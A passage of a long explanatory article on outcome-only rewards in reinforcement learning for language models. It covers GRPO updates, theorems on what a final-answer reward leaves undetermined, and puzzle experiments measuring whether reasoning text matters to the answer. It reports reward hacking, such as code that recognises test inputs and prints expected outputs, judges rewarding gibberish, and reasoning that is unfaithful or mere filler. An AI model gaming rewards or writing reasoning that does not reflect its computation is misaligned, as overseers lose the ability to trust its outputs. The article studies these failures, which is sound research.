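# Outcome-Only Rewards in AI Training: Odd Behaviour and Missing Capabilities

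## How models are trained on final results, and the two claims at issue

An outcome-only reward is a training score that depends only on the final result of a language model's work, such as a correct answer or a passed test. A process reward is a score for the intermediate steps. Developers use both in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. When a program checks the final result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

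The name dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe that replaced the learned scoring model of earlier recipes with a checking function. The method became standard within about a year. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) called it the de facto new major stage of training. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) wrote that essentially every major developer had released a "reasoning" model after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025.

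Critics make two linked claims about outcome-only rewards. The first is that these rewards leave the intermediate steps unconstrained, which produces odd behaviour. The second is that they work well only on capabilities the model already has, so capabilities still missing after training cause failures when the tasks change.

### One problem through the whole procedure

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a partly trained model's attempt at this problem: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The obvious method is to square twice, which gives a fourth-degree equation that splits into two quadratics, x² + x + 1 − a = 0 and x² − x − a = 0. Only one of their four roots, the positive root of the first quadratic, satisfies the original equation, because squaring introduced the other three. The correct answer is therefore (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, but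 a solver who adds all four roots without checking them gets 0.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek pretrained its network on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and computer code. After pretraining, the network can continue the text of our equation with something that looks like a solution and is occasionally correct.

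Many developers then add mid-training, which is further training on selected text between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some written-out reasoning.

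The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example outputs. The Olmo team used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning written by other language models. For our equation, an example would contain a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) followed by the answer. The team then trained the model on 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and after that used reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same order of stages, so the sequence is still in use. DeepSeek, however, trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. "Base model" therefore means, throughout, the model as it stands before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whatever training came before.

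During reinforcement learning, the model gets the equation and writes a response. One complete attempt, from prompt to final result, is called a rollout. Guo and colleagues drew 16 rollouts for each problem, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly by chance. Suppose that four of them end in the right formula, seven in 0 and the rest in something else. The pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed, is then 25%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the true pass rate is p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a pass rate of 25% gives a pass@4 of about 68%. Even a pass rate of 1% gives a pass@100 of about 63%, and much of the argument over the second claim is about the gap between that 1% and that 63%.

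A program now marks the attempts. The model has to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and the program compares it with a stored reference. The Olmo checker returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, using algebra software so that a correct formula in an unusual form still counts. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. None of these programs evaluates the reasoning. DeepSeek added a second reward, but only for placing the reasoning between the right markers.

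Then the training software changes the model, making every token of the four successful rollouts somewhat more likely and every token of the twelve failures somewhat less likely. The size of the change depends on how each rollout's score compares with its group's average. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps with 32 problems in each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. If all the attempts at a problem score the same, the model learns nothing from that problem. Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups. Before training their smaller model, they also removed any problem that it solved in more than 62.5% of its trial rollouts.

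*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives the goal of all this in exact form. Write x for the problem, z for the chain of thought and y for the correct answer. Training tries to raise the average, over all problems, of

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x),

where π stands for the probabilities the model assigns. The chain of thought appears only inside a sum over every possible chain of thought. Two models with the same total get the same expected reward, even if one reasons soundly and the other writes nonsense before a correct answer.

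One of the four successful rollouts might have dropped the second quadratic on the false ground that both its roots are negative. One root is positive, but the quadratic does have to be dropped, so the answer is still right. A rollout that earns the reward although its reasoning or method is wrong is a false positive. Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without computing anything.

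### Why developers score the result

When RLVR appeared, the main alternative was to collect human judgements of which of two answers was better, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and use that model as the scorer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, checkable rewards remove the subjectivity and cost of the human data, as well as the need to train a scorer. The saving is in human labour rather than computing. For their larger model, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that they used about five times as much computing to produce rollouts as to learn from them.

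A fixed program is also harder to exploit than a learned scorer. Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned scorers for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and lists only one remaining way for RLVR to fail, in which a solution passes the check without being correct. This broad category includes solutions that pass because a test suite is weak and, if "correct" also applies to the method, every false positive.

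DeepSeek was attracted mainly by the freedom of a reward that placed no constraint on the model's reasoning. Its researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow the model's search. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its rollouts grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although this stage of training included no examples of doing so. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) made a more direct comparison with imitation, testing a model trained with RLVR against a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning until it stopped improving. After a fairly short run, RLVR matched or beat the fine-tuned version in every area tested.

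### The claim about unconstrained steps

The worry is older than RLVR. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* that machine learning systems lie on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. They gave the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen many similar telescopes unfold.

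They had two reasons for preferring supervision of the process. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, take too long to produce an outcome that can be scored. And where an outcome is measurable, the measure is only a stand-in for what people want, so for a capable enough system, raising the measure will at some point be easier than doing the job. Their extreme examples were tampering with sensors and corrupting institutions. The post is an argument about future systems and reports no experiments. They also acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already outperformed systems built from meaningful parts. RLVR's successes have since added to that record.

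Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described a mechanism for the claim in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of everything in those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and in *Olmo 3* that score covers an average of more than 10,000 tokens. Karpathy said a person who had solved the problem would review the work and sort the good parts from the bad.

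When a useless step turns up as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones, training lowers its probability about as much as it raises it. Over enough rollouts these changes roughly cancel, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the step. The false remark about the negative roots is a worse case, because training favours it. Rollouts that include the remark drop the unwanted quadratic and tend to succeed, while rollouts that keep all four roots fail.

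Patel asked Karpathy why models aren't scored on each step instead. Karpathy said nobody has a good automatic way to do it, because a half-finished solution has no reference to be compared with, as a final answer does. A language model acting as judge can be exploited, and he recalled one that gave full marks to gibberish. He called reinforcement learning "terrible" but thought imitation, which came before it, was much worse.

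### The claim about missing capabilities

The second claim, from the same interview, draws on a failed project. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on Universe, a project that included an agent, a program that acts by itself, meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. In his words, "your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn". The network lacked representations, the internal features a trained network uses to pick out what matters in its input. He pointed out that developers now train computer-using agents with some success, but that they start from a language model that has acquired its representations in pretraining.

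Simple arithmetic supports his claim. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. DeepSeek's researchers, who are enthusiastic about the method, agree about the starting point. They write that pretraining on mathematics and code had enabled their model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

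Still, an agent that began with almost nothing is an extreme case. It shows that outcome-only reward can fail when the agent lacks a foundation, but leaves open how much foundation is enough and whether a model that can do most of a task will learn the rest.

The story also doesn't cover the last part of the claim, that unfilled gaps reappear when the tasks change. A reader commenting under Ought's post comes closer, saying that optimising for the outcome alone on one set of tasks, with no insight into the process, risks unwanted behaviour on others. This difference between the tasks a model was trained on and those it later meets is called distribution shift. Our equation gives a small example. If the first minus sign is changed to a plus, so that it reads √(a + √(a + x)) = x, squaring twice leads to exactly the same two quadratics, but the root to keep is now the positive root of the second.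 A model that had learned to discard that quadratic would have scored full marks in training and would now get the answer wrong.

### The case for leaving the steps alone

The opposing view is that people want the right result from the model, and that prescribing how to reach it passes on the limits and mistakes of whoever prescribed the method. Guo and colleagues write that a model trained to copy human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", and that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner most needs to see.

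Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, illustrate the point about error with examples from history. An agent trained on the expert reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. A human rater who approves or rejects an agent's actions in advance also limits what the agent can discover, because it cannot learn a better strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, had already concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

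The argument is strongest against steps that people dictate or judge by taste. It has less force against a mechanical check that each step is valid, as one of Silver and Sutton's own examples shows. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system, which accepts a proof only if every line follows. The final result there is the chain of steps itself, so an unsound method cannot earn the reward, as it can when only the final answer to a school competition problem is checked.

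Four kinds of evidence are relevant to the dispute. Mathematical theory can show what a single final score leaves undetermined, under assumptions that real training meets only roughly. Controlled training experiments vary the reward or the starting model and hold the rest fixed, but most use models far smaller than the leading ones. Studies of released models examine the systems people use, though outsiders can seldom tell which part of the training caused what they see. Tests on changed tasks measure how much of a trained skill remains when the tasks differ from those in training.

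## What theory says a single final reward leaves open

Critics of outcome-only reward often confuse two questions. The first is what the reward leaves undecided, however long training lasts. The second is how many extra rollouts a model needs because only the final result receives a score. Mathematical work on both starts from the formula that turns a score into a change in the model.

### How one score reaches every token

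Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give the formula in its simplest form. Write θ for the model's internal numbers, x for the problem, τ for a rollout and π(τ | x) for the probability that the model writes τ. After scoring τ, the training software changes θ by

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(τ | x).

The last factor is the direction in which θ has to move to make the rollout more likely. The learning rate η is a small fixed number that keeps each change small. The size of the advantage A scales the change, and its sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and A multiplies every term. Researchers call this a policy gradient update, where the policy is the rule a model uses to choose what to do next.

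Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version DeepSeek used for R1, computes the advantage by comparing rollouts for the same problem. If the rewards in a group are r₁, r₂ and so on, then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*).

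Now suppose that only one of the two correct rollouts is sound. The other miscopies the quadratic x² + x + 1 − a = 0 as x² − x + 1 − a = 0, then leaves out the minus sign in front of b in the quadratic formula. The two slips cancel, so the answer is right. Every token in both rollouts gets +1.73, including the tokens that contain the slips. The six wrong rollouts may include much correct algebra, and all of it gets −0.58.

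### Lucky errors average out

Karpathy complained to Patel that training raises the probability of every wrong turn in a successful attempt. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that outcome rewards give no guidance about the reasoning, so models can learn to rely on memorised patterns and surface cues. Karpathy's complaint is correct for a single update, but training consists of many updates, and the errors in successful attempts also turn up in failed ones.

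Suppose 20% of rollouts contain the slip in copying the quadratic. If 5% of those succeed and 30% of the others do, the overall pass rate is 25%. Out of twenty rollouts with the slip, one gets +1.73 and nineteen get −0.58. The total is about −9.2, so training makes the slip rarer.

The same calculation works for any step and any group size. In a group of G rollouts with K correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((G − K)/K) and each wrong one has −√(K/(G − K)). If every rollout reaches a point where it either takes a step s or doesn't, the average total push on s is

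√(K(G − K)) · (share of correct rollouts with s − share of wrong rollouts with s).

The slip appears in 4% of correct rollouts and about 25% of wrong ones, so a group of eight with two correct gives it an average push of −0.74. Because the square root is never negative, the direction of the push depends only on whether the step is more common among correct rollouts, which is equivalent to whether it raises the chance of success. When a rollout containing a harmful step succeeds by luck, rewarding that step adds noise but no lasting bias.

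The more harm a step does, the fewer rollouts it takes for the harm to stand out from the noise. If a step lowers the pass rate from 30% to 5%, the difference exceeds its sampling error after about four rollouts with the step and four without. If it lowers the pass rate from 25% to 24%, this takes about 3,700 of each. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training rollouts were enough to expose small faults in habits that recur across many problems, but probably not in habits that appear on only a few.

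Averaging doesn't help when an unsound step raises the chance of success, as the false remark about the negative roots does. More rollouts only strengthen the push towards that step. Rollouts also affect one another, because they all come from one network. Huang and colleagues calculate that an update on rollout j changes the log-probability of another rollout i by about η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ), where U is the gradient in the update formula. If the product of the two gradients is positive, an update that makes one rollout more likely also makes the other more likely. A mannerism with no effect on success can therefore spread if the network happens to link it to something useful.

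### What settles the choices the reward leaves open

When a step is equally common in correct and wrong rollouts, the bracket in the formula is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages that step. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same gap for whole models. With a right-or-wrong reward, infinitely many probability distributions over outputs earn the maximum. A model that always writes one particular correct solution scores the same as a model that spreads its outputs across all the correct solutions.

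Even our two slips could end up among these free choices. Once the model has miscopied the sign, the best thing it can do is leave out the minus sign in the formula, and training reinforces that. If the model came to make both slips every time, they would cancel in every quadratic equation, and it would earn the same reward as it would with the ordinary method.

The main influence on these free choices is the base model. Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from it, so that training maximises

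expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ a),

where a is the base model, π is the model in training, and KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under this objective, the best distribution gives each output y a probability proportional to a(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Every correct output gains by the same factor, so any two correct outputs keep the ratio they had in the base model. As β approaches zero, the result approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong outputs removed. In one of his small examples, the base model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and the remaining 50% goes to wrong ones. Filtering changes the three to 20%, 44% and 36%. If a base model wrote the sound solution and the double slip equally often, ideal training with this penalty would leave them equally common.

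Real training falls short of this ideal because a network can't represent every distribution exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the same example. One is close to the filtered model and is correct 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. By his formula, the second scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β to get more correct answers therefore tends to concentrate the model on a few outputs.

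The usual penalty also works in only one direction. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it discourages a model from writing what the reference model would seldom write, but not from abandoning valid methods the reference model used. A model can therefore settle on a shortcut with little penalty, provided the reference model already tended to use it.

Some recipes drop the penalty because their designers consider it too conservative for long chains of thought. Training still starts from the base model and may exaggerate its tendencies. In the simplest case, each possible output has its own adjustable score, and the average update to that score is proportional to p · (r − P), where p is the output's probability, r its reward and P the overall pass rate. Suppose two correct outputs have probabilities of 15% and 10%, so that P is 25%. Their scores rise in proportion to 0.1125 and 0.075, so the more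 common output gets further ahead even though both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

Each update also makes small random changes to the probability of choices that don't affect success, and these changes accumulate like the steps of a random walk. Once an option becomes rare, the model seldom tries it, so later updates have few chances to make it common again. Two runs from the same base model can therefore end with different habits by chance alone.

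Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result, that after an initial period of training, a single strategy very probably holds nearly all the probability for a given problem. A strategy here is a group of rollouts that rise and fall together during training. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, these groups matched recognisable solution methods. The theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, and assumes small learning rates, long rollouts and an accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. A fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this concentration, because a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next best will outweigh it.

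They also argue that the loss of strategies eventually causes accuracy to collapse, though they expect some runs to escape. R1-Zero was far more accurate after 10,400 updates than when it began, so a long run doesn't have to end in collapse. The theorem doesn't imply that the surviving strategy is sound.

The length of a model's outputs depends partly on how the training software weights each rollout. If the software divides a rollout's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, a wrong rollout of 4,000 tokens is discouraged a quarter as much per token as a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens, which favours long failures over short ones. If it doesn't divide, long rollouts have more influence on the update as a whole. Either way, length can drift even though the checker never measures it. Developers can settle such choices deliberately with a small additional reward, which *The Policy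 Cliff* (2025) analyses as a tie-breaker.

### How many more rollouts a final score requires

Other theorems compare how much data a learner needs with and without scores for each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed set of stored rollouts, labelled either with a reward for each step or with only the total reward. They prove that learning from totals requires more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, so the disadvantage does not grow exponentially with length. Totals had commonly been thought much less informative than step rewards.

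Their method uses the totals to reconstruct the step rewards. It searches a given set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any method that needs them. With N stored rollouts of H steps each, the error from the reconstruction is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N),

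where M is the number of candidate functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure and C measures coverage. For a given error, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many rollouts.

The reconstructed rewards could be too high at one step and too low at another, yet still add up to the right total. The proof deals with this by using positions that many rollouts pass through. If a position is common in the data, each way of reaching it occurs with many different continuations. An error in scoring the route can't cancel against all of them, so some totals will not match.

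The result depends on C, which compares how often a policy takes a given step from a given position with how often that step is taken from there in the stored rollouts. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two options that lead to the same next position. The stored rollouts contain random choices, and the policy we want to evaluate always takes the first option. It takes each step twice as often as the step occurs in the data, so C is 2, but its complete path appears in the data about once in 2²⁰ rollouts, or once in a million.

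For a language model, the position is usually all the text written so far, so once two solutions differ in wording, they never reach the same position again, even if they establish the same facts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces to coverage of whole rollouts, which can be exponentially worse. Their theorem refutes the claim that final scores are always much less informative, but it gives no comparable guarantee for ordinary token-by-token training.

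They also prove that final results can be turned into valid step rewards if the learner can start new rollouts from the middle of a solution. The right reward for a step is the change it makes in the chance of success. Suppose a model starts with a 25% chance, which falls to 5% after the miscopied sign and rises to 100% after the second slip. The step rewards are −20 and +95 percentage points, which add up to +75. A sound solution that goes from 25% to 100% also totals +75. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance, so maximising the total is equivalent to maximising the final result. Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, instead of the change, can produce a worse policy.

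The example also shows that such step rewards don't measure whether a step is correct, since the second slip gets the largest reward in the solution. Fan and colleagues also object to this way of labelling steps because a model can still reach the right answer after an incorrect step.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own rollouts during training, as RLVR does. Their algorithm needs on the order of C′ · d · H³/ε² rollouts, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward, d reflects the complexity of the functions being learned and C′ measures how easily one body of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The guarantee requires that the available functions include the true rewards and the true chances of success. It also requires that working backwards from the last step never leads outside a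 second, larger set of functions. This last condition is unnecessary when each action has a fixed result, as when a model adds a token to a text.

Unlike GRPO, the algorithm searches in each round for the most optimistic account of the rewards that still fits the data, then uses it to guide exploration. Chen and colleagues describe this search as computationally inefficient, and show that the simpler approach of fitting rewards first and exploring afterwards can get stuck where it gathers no useful data. Their bound shows that final rewards contain the information needed for learning, but not that current training methods find it.

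They also construct a two-step case in which outcome-only reward fails badly, even though the learner knows in advance how actions lead from one position to the next. The reward depends on d features. About d²/ε² rollouts are enough when each step has its own reward, but any algorithm that receives only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Going from 10 features to 20 multiplies d² by four but squares the exponential term. They show that the problem is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward stays flat unless the learner's choice comes close to one hidden direction.

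In the hard case, learning from the individual step rewards is easy because they have a simple form, but adding them together hides that form. The case has only two steps, so length can't be the source of the difficulty. It also doesn't contradict the positive theorem, which relies on good coverage.

### Long chains

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) does find that the number of final results an observer needs to tell whether a step was good or bad grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. Emadi assumes that good and bad versions of the step lead to overlapping situations later on, so that each further step preserves only a fraction c of the statistical difference between them. After k further steps, at most cᵏ of the difference is left. If c is 0.9, the initial difference is 0.1 on Emadi's scale and the observer has a million results, the observer can judge steps up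 to about 110 steps before the end. If c is 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps.

Sampling many rollouts from the same starting point does little to extend this range. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than ten independent ones. A larger sample also can't restore a difference that later steps have erased.

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues' result to coverage, which worsens exponentially with length in this setting. But the two theorems also concern different losses. A step beyond the horizon barely affects the final outcome. With c at 0.9, a step 110 places from the end can change the pass rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A model loses almost no reward by failing to learn whether such a step is sound, so it could do well by Jia and colleagues' measure while still getting these steps wrong.

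The assumption that differences fade is plausible where later work can repair an early mistake, or where many other things can go wrong. It is less plausible for a short derivation in which one wrong line ruins everything after it, because that mistake clearly affects the final result.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), reaches a much milder conclusion for a different task, training a verifier to read a chain of reasoning and judge whether it reaches the right answer. For a chain of n steps, training the verifier on the final result alone takes more examples than training it on labels for every step, by a factor that grows like n/ln n. This factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

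The result applies only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same distribution of answers. In Guo's argument, the reasoners are equally accurate overall, but each has a weakness at a different step. Step labels show directly which step is weak, which is slow to work out from final answers alone. If reasoners with the same answers always had the same intermediate steps, step labels would add nothing.

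This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, as Guo notes, since n/ln n is well within a polynomial factor. The derivation deserves some caution, because the two error bounds stated in the thesis differ only inside a logarithm, and dividing one by the other doesn't give n/ln n. The ratio therefore has to rest on the argument about hidden weaknesses. Guo also concedes that the bounds are too loose to predict how much data a model of ordinary size would need. An experiment on competition maths, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, offers some support. Outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels, while the formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels.

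### Training a judge on verdicts alone

Fan and colleagues also train a model to judge solutions, and their result is more favourable to outcome-only reward. The model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The idea is that a model that checks the steps properly will give better verdicts, so training on verdicts should improve the checking.

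They support this with a bound from information theory. The information that the written thinking contains about the correctness of the steps is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before thinking) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome once all step labels are known).

Suppose half the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which at first sight, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the second is 0.47 bits. If the step labels nearly determine the outcome, the third might be 0.1 bits. The thinking must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

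This guarantee is weak. When the step labels determine the outcome, a correct verdict already gives some information about them, because it reveals whether any step is wrong. Thinking that contained only the verdict would satisfy the bound without locating a mistake. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. On a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, training on about 3,200 solutions with known outcomes raised one small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 and another's from 63.8 to 77.7. When the second model had to give its labels without writing out any thinking, the gain was only 0.7 points.

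Fan and colleagues identify four conditions under which the transfer should weaken:

- The model can guess the verdict from superficial features of the solution, so it has no need to check the steps.
- Training fails to make the verdicts accurate.
- The correctness of the steps has only a loose connection with the outcome.
- The model is too weak to put a useful check into words.

Their experiments include examples of such failures. Average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points for agents that use tools, whose tasks can fail because an action is missing rather than wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at verdicts, but its step labels improved briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had found a shortcut for predicting the outcome. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.

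A judge evaluates someone else's solution, and checking the steps is often the best way to reach the right verdict. A solver, however, earns its reward by producing the answer, which it can do without ever examining its own steps, so only measurement can show how sound trained solvers' reasoning is.

### Efficient learning does not settle the method

Jia and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, measure success by how much less reward a policy earns than the best one available. A model that always makes our two cancelling slips earns as much as the best policy, so it counts as optimal. Better coverage or a more efficient algorithm would help training reach this level of reward sooner, but would not make it favour the sound method.

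In both papers' theorems, the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so scoring each step gives the learner more information about the same goal. A process reward for valid reasoning changes the goal, because the reward for a correct final answer is not the sum of scores for the validity of each step. If the eight attempts at the equation earned a reward only for a correct answer reached by valid steps, one rollout would succeed instead of two. The sound rollout would get +2.65, and the rollout with the two slips would get −0.38, the same as the failures.

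The way developers combine step scores also matters. Emadi describes a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being valid. If the scores are added, the expected total is 99 out of 100, yet the whole chain has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being valid. Training on the sum can therefore favour chains that are mostly right but invalid. Emadi proposes starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shifting to a reward that requires every step to be valid.

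## Experiments that reward only the final answer

An outcome-only reward does not favour any particular reasoning text when a model can reach the right answer whatever it writes beforehand. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by training small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and examining their reasoning text before and after training.

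### Two measures of the reasoning text

The first measure, causal importance, shows how far the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues take a finished rollout with T tokens of reasoning, cut the reasoning off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. They record the probability pₖ that it gives the answer it originally reached. They repeat this for every k and compute

causal importance = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

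where p_T is the probability after the full reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the full reasoning makes an answer 90% likely. If the answer was already 90% likely before the reasoning began, the score is 0. If it stays at 10% for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms). If the jump comes only at the end, the score is about 0.53.

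The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the remaining text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The rollout scores 1 if the model's two answers match and 0 if they differ, since a reader who needs the question needs something that the reasoning left out. The choice of reader made little difference, as the changes in sufficiency measured with GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97 with those measured with GPT-4o-mini.

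Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A string of errors counts as sufficient if it points clearly to one answer, and as causally important if the model follows it. Yu and colleagues also call sufficiency permissive, because text can pass with some steps missing. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Results on 40 puzzles

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks with automatic checkers. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that their starting models could sometimes solve, including small Sudoku grids, ciphers, word sorting and geometry. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All four could follow instructions but had not been trained with RLVR. For each task, the team ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight rollouts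 per example and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They rewarded only the answer.

In the main experiment, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both counts are close to half, so overall the training did not reliably raise or lower either measure. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

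One task gives the model a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as deleting a column, replacing every 8 with a 6 or reflecting the grid along its diagonal. Accuracy improved with training, but the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the list: first remove the third column, then replace the 8s, then remove the second row, and so on. The model never wrote out a grid in its reasoning, so a reader without the question could not have produced the answer. For futoshiki, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid to satisfy "greater than" signs, Llama's reasoning after training consisted of the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

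Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning finished an average of 5.3 points lower in accuracy than those that answered immediately. On the other tasks, writing reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on either measure being good. In the first group of tasks, the network could evidently learn to work out the answer while reading the question, and the reasoning it then wrote was a by-product.

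The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low causal importance and low sufficiency on most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

The results also differed by subject. On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point accuracy gain is below the 50-point mark from the puzzles, so that mark is only a rough guide.

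Yu and colleagues present one of the maths solutions as an example of longer and clearer reasoning after training. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. The solution is a false positive because it describes the wrong shape, even though it has concrete steps that lead to its answer, as both measures require.

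### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models seldom produced useful reasoning on some tasks because it was too unlike their usual writing. To test this, they took eight tasks with scores near zero on both measures and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, without the separate final-answer field, and then ran RLVR as before. The approximate scores at the end of training were as follows.

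| Expert solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
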